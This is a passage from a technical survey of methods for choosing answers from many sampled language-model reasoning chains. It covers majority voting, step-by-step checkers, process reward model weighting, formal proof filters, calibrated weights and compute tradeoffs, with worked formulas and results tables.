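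The gains Xiao measured came from sampling. Single runs averaged 70.7% accuracy, and a vote over 16 runs reached 74.6%. Drawing extra samples on questions where the vote was close raised accuracy to 77.3%, which matched a vote over 512 chains on every question but used an average of 63 chains per question. Adding chains from a second model on three types of question raised it to 79.4%, though Xiao chose those types using feedback from the test set.

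### How errors compound over the steps

False rejections are hard to avoid when every step has to pass. If the checker passes a sound step with probability $p$ and its errors on different steps are independent, a sound chain of $m$ steps survives with probability $p^m$. At $p = 0.95$, a sound chain of eight steps survives only 66% of the time.

Taking a majority of three verdicts on each step should help a great deal. If the three verdicts are independent, a sound step passes with probability

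$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.857 + 0.135 = 0.993,$$

and the eight-step chain survives 94% of the time. The effect is larger for longer chains.

| Steps in a sound chain | Survival, one verdict per step | Survival, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 97% |
| 8 | 66% | 94% |
| 20 | 36% | 86% |

Ling and colleagues measured how much extra verdicts helped on AddSub. With one verdict per step, the checker passed 86% of the sound chains. With three or five it passed 90%, and with ten it passed 92%. If the verdicts had been independent, three would have passed about 95% or more, regardless of the number of steps. The checker was evidently making many of the same mistakes each time it checked a step, and voting can't remove those.

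Extra verdicts barely helped catch flawed chains. The check caught 38% of them with one, three or five verdicts and 40% with ten. If this experiment used 50 sound and 50 flawed chains, like the main one, then going from one verdict to ten kept three more sound chains and caught one more flawed chain, using ten times the compute.

Even independent verdicts would mainly increase the number of survivors rather than improve their quality. Let $q$ be the probability that the checker passes a bad step. A chain of $m$ steps with $b$ bad ones survives with probability $p^{m-b}q^b$, so a sound chain of the same length is

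$$\frac{p^m}{p^{m-b}q^b} = \left(\frac{p}{q}\right)^b$$

times as likely to survive. The length of the chain cancels out. Take eight steps with one bad one, and a checker that passes the bad step half the time. With single verdicts, the flawed chain survives 35% of the time, compared with 66% for a sound one. With a majority of three, the figures are 48% and 94%. The ratio between them has barely moved, from 1.9 to 2.0. If the checker passes the bad step more often than not, a majority vote makes it even more likely to pass, as Condorcet's theorem implies for voters who are usually wrong. Rejecting a step on any one objection has the opposite effect.

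The rule also favours shorter chains. Suppose the right answer needs eight sound steps, while a tempting wrong answer takes four steps, one of them bad, and the checker passes that bad step 80% of the time. If the checker gives one verdict per step and passes each sound step with probability $p = 0.95$, the sound chain survives 66% of the time and the flawed one 69%, so the filter slightly increases the wrong answer's share of the vote. How a program divides the text into steps can therefore affect which answer wins.

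### How filtering changes the share of valid chains

If a share $\pi$ of the chains is valid, and the checker passes a fraction $a$ of the valid chains and a fraction $b$ of the flawed ones, Bayes' rule gives the share of valid chains among the survivors:

$$\pi' = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)b}.$$

The filter multiplies the ratio of valid to flawed chains by $a/b$. The next table shows the formula's results for the pass rates that Ling and colleagues measured, treated here as rates for whole chains.

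| Valid before filtering | After whole-chain check ($a$ = 97%, $b$ = 93%) | After step check, six-dataset average ($a$ = 85%, $b$ = 46%) | After step check, GSM8K ($a$ = 84%, $b$ = 16%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 32% | 57% |
| 50% | 51% | 65% | 84% |
| 80% | 81% | 88% | 95% |

If only one sampled chain in five is valid, about two-thirds of the chains that pass the average step check are flawed. Passing is therefore much weaker evidence that a chain is valid on hard questions than on easy ones, even when the checker's error rates are the same on both.

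In practice, the error rates also tend to be worse on hard questions. The counts for close GSM8K questions imply that the checker passed 79% of the sound chains and 49% of the flawed ones. Passing the check therefore multiplies the odds that a chain is sound by 1.6, compared with 5.25 in the last column of the table, so the checker was much less useful on the questions where the filter could change the result. The close questions may be harder to check, or the test items may have been single, plainly wrong steps, as the captions suggest, in which case the 84% catch rate never applied to whole chains.

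The ratio $a/b$ can also rank checkers differently than average accuracy does. Ling and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-13B, an open model, on 2,000 steps that GPT-3.5-turbo had labelled. Training lowered the share of valid items it passed from 84% to 58% and raised the share of flawed items it caught from 29% to 74%. The trained model's average accuracy was 66%, below GPT-3.5-turbo's 69%, but it multiplies the odds that a chain is valid by 2.2, compared with 1.85 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Starting from an even mix, 69% of its survivors would be valid, compared with 65%. However, it discards 42% of the valid chains, which may be acceptable when there are many chains to spare and the user cares most about the soundness of the one they read.

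### Formal proof as the filter

With a formal tool such as Lean, or the similar system Isabelle, a false acceptance has to enter through the translation from ordinary language.

Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Trust*, used Isabelle to filter chains before a vote. Their chains came from Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text. The method runs as follows:

1. Sample 64 chains for the question and extract the answer from each.
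2. Have a language model translate the question and the proposed answer into a formal claim. For "how many students are in the Math Club?" and the answer 40, the claim is that the number equals 40 given the conditions in the question.
3. Have the model translate the chain into a formal outline, with its main steps in order. Automatic provers try to fill in the small gaps between them.
4. Make ten such attempts for each chain, and keep the chain if at least one attempt yields a complete proof.
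5. Return the most frequent answer among the surviving chains. If none survives, take an ordinary vote over all of them.

The last stage differs from Ling and colleagues' proposal to output "unknown" when every chain fails, and shows that Zhou and colleagues mainly wanted correct answers. Their results for chains from the 62-billion-parameter Minerva are below.

| Dataset | Plain vote | Filter, Minerva translates | Filter, GPT-3.5 translates the claims |
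|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.2% | 71.4% | 79.4% |
| MATH, number theory | 23.7% | 31.9% | 36.1% |
| MATH, algebra | 60.8% | 61.8% | 63.2% |
| MATH, prealgebra | 59.2% | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| MultiArith (simple arithmetic) | 96.6% | 98.8% | 99.0% |

This filter improved the vote on every dataset, which Ling and colleagues' filter did not. The middle column is the fairer comparison because it uses a single model throughout. Turning a word problem into equations is a large part of solving it, so some of the extra gain in the last column may come from a second model translating the question more accurately. The gain was smaller for better solvers. With the 62-billion-parameter model as translator, filtering added 20.7 points on GSM8K for chains from the smallest Minerva, 4.2 points for the middle one and 3.2 points for the largest.

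Much of the improvement came without checking steps. Zhou and colleagues also tested a version that skipped the outline in stage 3 and had the provers try to prove the claim directly, so it checked only the answer. On number theory, this version scored 29.2%, two-thirds of the way from the plain vote's 23.7% to the full method's 31.9%. On prealgebra it scored 60.3%, again more than half of the gain. The outline accounted for the whole gain only on algebra, where the answer-only version scored 60.7%, about the same as the plain vote. Checking only the answer would pass the die chain, even though a faithful translation of its steps would fail.

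Two other systems translate a solution into a form a computer can run, then vote among the results that pass a check. In *Not All Votes Count!* (2024), a model turns each chain into a Python program, and the system drops chains that the program doesn't support. This removed most, but not all, of the incorrect solutions. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) does something similar for multiple-choice logic puzzles. It samples plans for formalising the puzzle, runs each formal version through a solver, and keeps those that run and leave exactly one option possible. A majority vote over these gives the answer, and if none remain, the question counts as a failure. The check removes translations that are too loose or contradict themselves, but it doesn't catch those that leave a wrong option as the only one possible.

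### How much reasoning can be formalised

Zhou and colleagues left out geometry and probability because Isabelle had limited support for them. Even in well-supported areas, a strict formal filter can discard most correct solutions. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) translated solutions into Coq, another proof system, and found that fewer than 10% of the correct solutions had a formal version that passed.

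*Safe*, which formalises one step at a time, did better. GPT-4o translated the steps, and a prover model tried up to 16 times to prove each resulting statement. Each step then received one of four labels: nothing to verify, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved. The prover succeeded on 81.2% of 30,809 statements, and on 72.3% of those about geometry.

That rate is high for a single statement, but if each statement independently had an 81.2% chance of being proved, a chain with five statements would pass a rule requiring proof of every step only 35% of the time. Some statements go unproved because the step is wrong, others because the translation is faulty or the prover couldn't prove a true statement, and the label doesn't distinguish between these cases. So *Safe* does not discard chains. A small network turns the sequence of labels into a score, which the system combines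 with a PRM's score to choose one of five chains.

On MATH-500, combining the PRM with the formal labels raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 50.5% with a plain vote to 60.0%. The PRM alone reached 58.1%, and the formal labels alone reached 55.1%. For GPT-4o, the formal labels alone matched the plain vote at 78.9%, and the combination reached 80.4%. The formal check averaged about seven proof attempts per step, each requiring a call to a language model.

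Outside mathematics, a step usually depends on facts that the chain never states. In *VeriCoT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate each step into logical formulas and supply any missing premises needed to support it. In their example, Charlie was born in 2005, and a step claims that he is at most 18 in 2023. This follows only if a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The model supplies that premise as common sense, and the solver Z3 confirms that the step follows. A claim that Charlie is at most 15 would fail because the premises don't support it.

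Feng and colleagues checked one chain per question and took no vote. The last column of the table below follows from the other three.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Right answers, all chains | Right answers, passing chains | Right-answer chains rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 44% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 74% |
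| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 83% |

On the logic puzzles, passing the check is strong evidence that the answer is right. On the biomedical questions, keeping only the chains that pass raises accuracy by three points but discards three-quarters of the right answers, though some of those may have rested on bad reasoning. Filtering chains this way before a vote would often leave none to count. If ten tax-law chains each had an independent 15.2% chance of passing, none would pass on about one question in five. But chains for the same question probably tend to fail together, which would make empty votes more common.

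The translators in all these measurements date from 2025 or earlier. A current model could probably formalise a larger share, but we would still need to know whether a given translation is right.

### Proving the wrong statement

A correct proof of a mistranslated claim looks exactly like a successful check. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, if the translation of 1 − 2 + 3 declares the numbers to be natural numbers, which can't be negative, Isabelle evaluates 1 − 2 as 0 and the whole expression as 3 instead of 2. The check would then pass a chain that ends in 3, with a valid proof, and reject a chain that ends in the correct answer, 2.

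A translation can also drop a condition. If a question asks for a positive $x$ and the formal version leaves out "positive", the answer "2 or −2" becomes provable. Or it can introduce a contradiction, such as requiring $x$ to be both above and below zero. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so every answer to that question would pass.

Contradictions are the easiest of these to detect. Zhou and colleagues replaced the claim with the statement "false" and ran the provers again. If the provers could prove it, the assumptions were contradictory, and they discarded the translation. For other errors, they had the language model check whether the formal claim matched the question. This second filter mattered more. Without it, accuracy on prealgebra fell from 61.0% to 58.4%, below the 59.2% of a plain vote.

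The guarantee therefore depends on a language model's judgement. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) tested how good such judgements are when the error is small. For each of 800 mathematical problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four altered versions of a correct formal statement. Each version had a different meaning but was more than 95% identical to the original in its characters. Two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, judged about 9% of the altered versions to be faithful.

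A 9% error rate can grow quickly under a rule that keeps a chain if any one of ten attempts succeeds. If all ten translations were unfaithful and the judge had an independent 9% chance of passing each one, at least one would pass 61% of the time. That translation would still have to be provable, which protects against most errors but not those that happen to make the chain's wrong answer true.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) adds mechanical tests to the model's judgement. One test evaluates the formal statement numerically and compares the result with the source, which would expose the natural-number error above. The other checks whether the statement is trivially true because its assumptions conflict. These tests found mistakes that all the model judges in the experiments had missed, including some in the original text rather than in the translation. But they work only for statements that a computer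 can evaluate numerically or that come with a complete proof.

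## Weighting each vote by the quality of its steps

A filter uses a checker's findings only to keep or discard a chain, so a chain that barely passed counts as much as one with no visible flaw. A PRM scores every step, and a system can use those scores to give better chains more weight in the vote. It first has to combine the step scores into one score for the chain, then decide how much a chain with that score should count.

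### From step scores to a chain score

Suppose a PRM scored the three steps of the die chain 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The two miscounts score low, and the subtraction scores high because its arithmetic is right. The table applies three common rules to these scores and to two chains in which every step scores 0.95.

| Rule | Die chain | Five steps at 0.95 | Twenty steps at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the step scores | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
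| Lowest step score | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Score of the last step | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, multiply the step scores. They treat each score as the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are, so the product is the probability that the whole chain is valid. But each step scored below 1 lowers the product, so the twenty-step chain scores less than half as much as the five-step one. A vote weighted by these scores favours short chains, as the every-step filter did.

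The minimum avoids most of this, but it doesn't distinguish a chain with one doubtful step from a chain with five. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025) use the minimum in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, and Liu (2026) calls it the standard choice for the Qwen PRMs tested in *LLMs as a Jury*. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores and found only minor differences between the product and the minimum.

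The last step's score is useful only if it reflects all the earlier steps. Han and colleagues train their PRM to do this by labeling every step after the first error in a training chain as incorrect too. If a PRM judged each step separately, using the last step's score would give the die chain 0.9.

The training labels also determine what a high score means. Human labels like those behind Lightman and colleagues' PRM are expensive, so Math-Shepherd, a PRM from 2024, uses labels based on how often a model reached the right answer when it continued each partial solution several times. Han and colleagues go further and label every step correct in training chains that end in the right answer. That rule would count the die chain as good reasoning. A PRM trained on such labels may predict final answers well, but its high scores are weaker evidence that the steps are sound.

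### Picking the best chain or adding up the scores

One way to use the chain scores is to return the answer of the highest-scoring chain, which the literature calls best-of-N. Another is to add up the scores behind each answer and return the answer with the largest total:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the score of chain $i$. Setting every $x_i$ to 1 gives the plain vote.

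Suppose three of five chains end in A with a score of 0.7 each, and the other two end in B with 0.9 each. The plain vote picks A by three to two. The weighted vote, which adds up the scores for each answer, also picks A, by 2.1 to 1.8. Best-of-N picks B because the highest-scoring chains end in B.

A weighted vote can behave much like a plain count when the scores are nearly equal, and much like best-of-N when they are widely spread. Wang and colleagues got nearly equal weights from the model's own probabilities. *Score × Decoder* (2026) reports that some scores derived from token probabilities ranged so widely that a single chain could outweigh all the rest.

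Weighted voting with a trained checker dates back at least to DiVeRSe, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2022. A year later, Lightman and colleagues used best-of-N. They also tried weighted voting but saw no noticeable improvement.

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the three rules on identical chains in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*. The table gives their MATH-500 results for the five PRMs they report in detail, averaged over five language models, with 112 chains per question.

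| PRM | Plain vote | Best-of-N | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.3% | 59.1% | 57.3% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 53.3% | 54.2% | 56.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-DeepSeek | 53.3% | 50.1% | 54.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral | 53.3% | 49.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 53.3% | 48.3% | 54.1% |

Weighted voting beat plain voting with every PRM, though by less than a point with three of them. Best-of-N depended heavily on the PRM, gaining almost six points with the first and losing five with the last. Han and colleagues tested those two PRMs on ProcessBench, where the first scored 73.5 and the last 56.5 on a combined measure of catching errors and passing sound solutions.

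Best-of-N is fragile because a single overrated chain can decide the answer, and every extra wrong chain adds to that risk. On a larger set of MATH questions with only 32 chains each, best-of-N beat the plain vote with four of the five PRMs, compared with two of five here. The questions also differ, so the number of chains may not fully explain the change. Best-of-N did worst when Kuang and colleagues used a model's confidence in its own chains as the score. On MATH-500, it got 36.7% right, while the plain and weighted votes both got 61.3%.

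### The best weight for a vote

Adding up raw scores gives a chain that scores 0.9 about 1.3 times the weight of one that scores 0.7, but that ratio isn't necessarily right. If a model's correct chains nearly always score above 0.85, then a score of 0.7 is evidence that the chain is wrong, even though it looks like fairly confident approval.

Kuang and colleagues derived the weight that a vote should have instead. Let $q$ be the probability that a chain for this question is right, and $K$ the number of candidate answers. Let $f_1(x)$ and $f_0(x)$ be the probability densities of a score $x$ among right and wrong chains. They make several assumptions:

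- Given the right answer, the chains are independent of one another.
- A chain's score depends on that chain and the right answer, but not on the other chains.
- All candidate answers are equally likely beforehand, and a wrong chain is equally likely to end in any of the wrong answers.

Now suppose that $a$ is the right answer. A chain that ends in $a$ is then right, which has probability $q$, and its score has density $f_1(x_i)$. Any other chain is wrong. It had probability $(1-q)/(K-1)$ of ending where it did, and its score has density $f_0(x_i)$. The log-likelihood of everything observed is

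$$\sum_{i:\,a_i = a}\big[\ln f_1(x_i) + \ln q\big] + \sum_{i:\,a_i \ne a}\Big[\ln f_0(x_i) + \ln\tfrac{1-q}{K-1}\Big].$$

Subtract the value this would have if every chain were wrong. That value is the same for every candidate $a$, so subtracting it doesn't change which answer wins. The second sum cancels, and each chain that ends in $a$ contributes

$$w_i = \ln\frac{f_1(x_i)}{f_0(x_i)} + \ln\frac{q(K-1)}{1-q}.$$

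The first term is the log of how much more likely the score is for a right chain than for a wrong one. The second reflects the model's reliability and is the same for every chain on a question. If the scores carry no information, the first term is zero and the formula reduces to a plain vote, as long as $q$ is above $1/K$, the accuracy of a random guess.

To apply this to the five chains above, suppose that a score of 0.9 is three times as likely for right chains as for wrong ones, that 0.7 is a quarter as likely, and that the reliability term is $\ln 2$. With two candidate answers, that means $q = 2/3$. The weights are

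$$w(0.9) = \ln 3 + \ln 2 \approx 1.79, \qquad w(0.7) = \ln\tfrac{1}{4} + \ln 2 \approx -0.69.$$

A's three votes total −2.08 and B's two total 3.58, so B wins, although both the plain vote and the raw weights chose A.

The gap between the totals corresponds to odds of 288 to 1 in favour of answer B, which is high for only five chains. The odds are this high because the formula treats each chain as independent evidence. With only one of the two B chains, they would be 48 to 1. If both B chains contain the same misreading and the PRM missed it twice for the same reason, the second chain adds no evidence, but the formula still multiplies the odds by six. Question B from the earlier comparison, where every wrong chain ends in the same answer, also violates the last assumption in the list.

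In this derivation, a chain is "right" if its final answer is right. The die chain would count as right, and its scores would help determine $f_1$. The formula is therefore meant to get more answers right, and a large weight doesn't guarantee that a chain's reasoning is sound.

### What a negative weight means

In the example, each chain with a score of 0.7 counts against its own answer, whereas filtering out those chains would only stop them from adding support for A. The weight is negative because low PRM scores are much more common among wrong chains, which makes a low score evidence that the chain's answer is wrong. The weighting would contradict the PRM only if a chain's weight fell as its score rose.

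Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, instead describes the finding as an optimiser voting against its verifier. Shu writes that Kuang and colleagues attribute the negative weights to a failure of their independence assumption. But Kuang and colleagues derived the formula that produces these weights by assuming independence, and they explain the weights by treating low-scoring chains as evidence against the answers those chains support. Shu hypothesises that a PRM may share errors with the model it scores, so that a negative weight cancels their common bias. That could happen, but Shu tested no PRM, and the hypothesis isn't needed to explain why low scores get negative weights.

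A simpler formula that Kuang and colleagues also tried makes the effect easier to see. It sets the weight to $x - b$, where $b$ is a fixed offset. An answer with $n$ votes then has a total of

$$n \times (\text{mean score} - b).$$

With $b = 0$ this is ordinary weighted voting, in which an answer can win because it has more chains, even if they are mediocre. Raising $b$ makes the number of chains matter less. In the five-chain example, B wins as soon as $b$ exceeds 0.3, when all the weights are still positive, so the winner can change without any negative weights. Kuang and colleagues searched for the best offset on questions with known answers and found that it was above zero for all five language models.

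The sign does matter when every chain scores badly. If three chains ended in A and one in C, all with a score of 0.7, the totals would be −2.08 and −0.69, and C would win because fewer rejected chains support it. This is sensible if the PRM judges this kind of question well. But if it scores every chain low because the topic is unfamiliar, the rule picks the least popular answer for no good reason.

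### How much calibration gains

In practice, nobody knows $f_1$, $f_0$ or $q$ for a new question, so Kuang and colleagues estimated weights from questions with known answers. They paired five language models, from the Mistral, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with seven PRMs. For each of the 35 pairs, they fitted the weights on 1,000 questions from MATH, or on 100 from MATH-500, and tested them on other questions from the same set. The most successful version was

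$$w(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b},$$

with only the offset $b$ to fit. Averaged over all pairs, it outperformed ordinary weighted voting with about 37.1% of the computation on MATH and 21.3% on MATH-500. For a full batch, that would mean about 12 chains instead of 32, and 24 instead of 112.

These savings come from small gains in accuracy. For the five PRMs with detailed results, calibration raised the average from 60.2% to 62.2% on MATH with 32 chains, and from 55.3% to 56.0% on MATH-500 with 112 chains. Accuracy rises so slowly with more chains that even a small improvement can equal the gain from adding dozens of them. The MATH-500 test used only 300 questions, so the gain there is about two questions per model. The larger MATH test used questions from the dataset's training set, which was also the source of the human-labelled data for one of the PRMs, so that PRM may have performed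 better there than it would on new questions.

The version closest to the theory, which estimated the two score distributions and the reliability term separately, averaged about two points less than the simple formula on MATH. Kuang and colleagues found that the best weights vary a lot from question to question, while weights fitted in advance are the same for every question. Their estimates of $q$ were also off by more than 0.2 on average for most PRMs. When they used the known answers to each test question to set its weights, accuracy with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on MATH reached 66.5%, compared with 63.3% for the simple formula and 57.1% for the plain vote. No real system could do this, but the result suggests that the scores contain more information than a single set of weights can use.

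The gains carried over to other subjects. On questions from eleven areas including law, history and physics, with 16 chains from Llama-3.1-8B, the plain vote scored 54.6%, the ordinary weighted vote 57.7% and the calibrated one 58.8%. When Kuang and colleagues fitted the weights on one subject and tested them on the others, the calibrated vote still beat the ordinary weighted vote by about half a percentage point.

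### Consulting the scores only when the vote is close

If many chains agree, the PRM may do more harm than good. Han and colleagues therefore proposed a hybrid rule. If at least half of the chains end in the same answer, the system returns it. Otherwise, it scores each chain by its lowest-scoring step and returns the answer of the chain with the highest score.

They sampled 128 chains from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct for each of the 500 questions in MATH-500. On more than half of the questions, every chain was right, and on roughly 100, none was, so the rule for choosing among chains could matter on fewer than 150 questions. The plain vote was reliable when the right answer appeared in more than 60 chains and often failed when it appeared in fewer than 20. Best-of-N corrected some of those failures but got some questions wrong where the plain vote was reliable. The hybrid rule avoided many of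 these new errors, and with this model it beat both plain voting and best-of-N for every PRM they tried.

Questions A and B show how the rule can go wrong. On question A, the right answer leads with 35% of the votes, and a plain vote over many chains nearly always finds it. Since no answer has half the votes, the hybrid relies on a single chain instead. On question B, 65% of the chains share one wrong answer, so the hybrid returns it without checking any steps. The rule helps most when the leading answer is wrong but has less than half of the votes.

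A second rule from the same paper uses both signals on every question. For each answer, it takes the number of votes and the mean chain score, rescales each so that the highest value is 1 and the lowest is 0, and averages the two. Han and colleagues found this more robust than the first rule in most settings. However, the rescaling discards the size of each lead. If there are only two answers, and one leads on votes while the other leads on score, they always tie, whether the votes split three to two or 127 to one.

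Neither rule helps when one signal is much worse than the other. With chains from GPT-4o on GSM-Plus, a set of altered school maths problems, plain voting did much worse than best-of-N with two of the three PRMs. In those two cases, adding the votes did not improve on the PRM alone.

### Asking other models for an answer

Liu instead tested judging the chains by whether other models reach the same answer. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 chains for each question. Three other models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each solved the question once without seeing those chains. The "jury" rule picked the chain whose answer was reached by the most of these three models and broke ties by the number of votes among the 12 chains. The table compares this rule with best-of-N selection by four trained verifiers. The first two are PRMs, AceMath scores the solution as a whole, and ThinkPRM writes out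 a critique.

| How the answer is chosen from the 12 chains | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 95.2% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-235B scores its own chains | 93.2% | 26.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 92.8% | 29.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6% | 32.3% | 50.0% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 95.6% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 93.6% | 26.8% | 33.3% |
| Jury of other models | 96.6% | 35.9% | 56.7% |
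| At least one chain right | 98.6% | 53.0% | 56.7% |

The plain vote beat three of the four verifiers on MATH-500 and all four on GPQA, a set of science questions outside the verifiers' training in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which made best-of-N worthwhile in Kuang and colleagues' experiment, did worse than the plain vote on all three sets. The chains here came from a much stronger model, so there were fewer mistakes for the PRM to catch and more correct answers it could replace with wrong ones. Liu didn't test weighted voting, so the table doesn't show whether the scores would have helped as weights.

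The jury did best or tied for best on every benchmark, but its lead over the plain vote on GPQA could be due to chance. The large gain on AIME 2024 comes from just 30 questions, and part of it probably reflects stronger jurors. When DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the 12 chains, a plain vote got 63.3% right, more than any method could get from Qwen's chains. Liu also compared panels of different models with repeated samples from single models of the same average accuracy. The mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME 2024, but the difference ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

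Liu acknowledges that a jury doesn't beat its best member when the members differ greatly in ability. A jury also takes more compute than a PRM, because each juror generates a full solution while a PRM only reads one. Like any vote on answers, it doesn't check the reasoning.

### More chains or more checks

Comparing votes with and without step checks at the same number of chains favours checking, because it ignores the computation the checks require. Fadeeva and colleagues report accuracy and computation for chains generated by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and scored by a 7-billion-parameter PRM. Their five test sets cover MATH, olympiad mathematics, school science, everyday knowledge and logic puzzles. They measure computation in trillions of operations per MATH question.

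| Method | Computation | MATH | Average of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote, 5 chains | 9 | 75.2% | 53.0% |
| Plain vote, 25 chains | 45 | 76.5% | 56.2% |
| Weighted vote, 5 chains | 52 | 78.0% | 54.5% |
| Weighted vote, 25 chains | 253 | 80.5% | 59.4% |

The methods in the two middle rows used about the same amount of computation. Weighting did better on MATH, whose training questions supplied the PRM's training data, but a plain vote over 25 chains did better on average. When both methods used 25 chains, weighting added 3.2 points but took nearly six times the computation. That would be enough for a plain vote over about 140 chains, so the comparison doesn't show which method is the better use of the computation. The PRM was much larger than the model that wrote the chains, so scoring a chain took almost five times as much computation as writing it. With a large model and a small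 PRM, scoring would add little computation.

Fadeeva and colleagues got more from the PRM by using it while generating the chains. Their method samples possible next steps one at a time and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score and on a second model's estimate of whether the solution will succeed. A plain vote over five such chains averaged 63.1% and used 290 trillion operations. A search that always kept the highest-scoring steps used 339 trillion and averaged 46.0%, below the 47.9% for a single unchecked chain.

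Checkers that write out their reasoning are far more expensive. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, had one model both solve problems and judge whole solutions, and returned the solution with the highest average verdict. If a check is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, then $N$ chains with $r$ checks each cost

$$N(1 + \lambda r)$$

times as much as one chain. In their main experiment $\lambda$ was 2 and $r$ was 32, so every checked chain cost as much as 65 unchecked ones. With equal numbers of chains, the checker needed only a quarter as many as the plain vote to reach the same accuracy. With equal computation, the plain vote was ahead until the budget became large.

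| Model and test | Computation to match the vote | Computation for a larger gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 128 times, for 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times, for almost double the accuracy |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 512 times, for 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 64 times, for 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times, for 2.5% |

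The MATH tests used 128 problems, so a gain of 1.7% is about two of them. Checking eventually wins because the plain vote had stopped improving by around 128 chains. Checking helped most on hard problems, where the right answer can be too rare to win a vote. The results might have favoured checking more if Singhi and colleagues had used the verdicts to weight votes instead of using best-of-N, which was often the weaker rule in Kuang and colleagues' data. A separate checker might also have done better. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* reports that a model approves its own solutions about ten times as often as an independent checker does, enough to make self-checking a net loss.

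Equal-budget comparisons from 2026 haven't overturned this. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) found that Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which a model criticises and revises its own work, do worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens for models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a system that answers a question only if it can certify the steps of its solution. The system used about 44,800 tokens per problem, enough for eight ordinary chains from Qwen3-14B. Over three runs, it certified 105 answers, of which 92 were right (87.6%), while 29 of 35 answers from the vote were right (82.9%). The three runs covered the same problems, so the 105 answers aren't independent, and the five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

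A system can also save computation by checking only some partial solutions. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), checking every partial solution on MATH-500 took 64 verifier calls and gave 45.0% accuracy. A version that chose which ones to check used 54 calls and reached 51.8%.

Singhi and colleagues measured how best to divide a growing budget $C$ between chains and checks in a system that checks every chain. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the best number of chains grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks per chain as $C^{0.39}$. A system with ten times the budget should therefore use about 3.7 times as many chains and 2.5 times as many checks per chain.

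## Checking one chain several times

A model can pass a solution on one reading and reject it on the next, because it samples its verdicts just as it samples solutions. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) measured this for two open models that graded olympiad proofs. The more times the models checked each proof, the less often all the verdicts agreed. Using several checks therefore requires a rule for combining them. One rule is to follow the majority, as Ling and colleagues did with three verdicts per step. Another is to reject the solution if any check rejects it.

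### Following the majority or heeding any objection

If each check flags an error with probability $p$, and the verdicts are independent, then at least one of $r$ checks flags an error with probability $1-(1-p)^r$. Condorcet's formula, with $r$ in place of $N$, gives the probability that most of them do. Verdicts from one model are seldom independent, however.

Suppose a check catches a flaw 30% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound solution 3% of the time.

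| Rule | Flawed solutions rejected | Sound solutions accepted | Effect of acceptance on the odds that a solution is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 30% | 97% | × 1.4 |
| Majority of five | 16% | over 99.9% | × 1.2 |
| Any objection among five | 83% | 86% | × 5.1 |

The majority of five catches fewer flaws than a single check. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) derives the exact change from adding two more voters to a panel of $2k+1$:

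$$\binom{2k+1}{k}\,p^{k+1}(1-p)^{k+1}(2p-1).$$

Whether adding checks to a majority vote raises or lowers the catch rate depends only on whether $p$ is above one half. At $p = 0.3$, the catch rate falls from 30% with one check to 21.6% with three and 16.3% with five. This decline follows from Condorcet's theorem when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

The last column of the table gives the pass rate for sound solutions divided by the pass rate for flawed ones, the same ratio used for the filters discussed earlier. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that when several independent checkers must all accept, their ratios multiply. Here each pass has a ratio of 0.97/0.70, so five passes multiply the odds that a solution is sound by $(0.97/0.70)^5 \approx 5.1$. If one solution in five is sound to begin with, 56% of those accepted under the any-objection rule are sound, compared with 23% under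 the majority rule.

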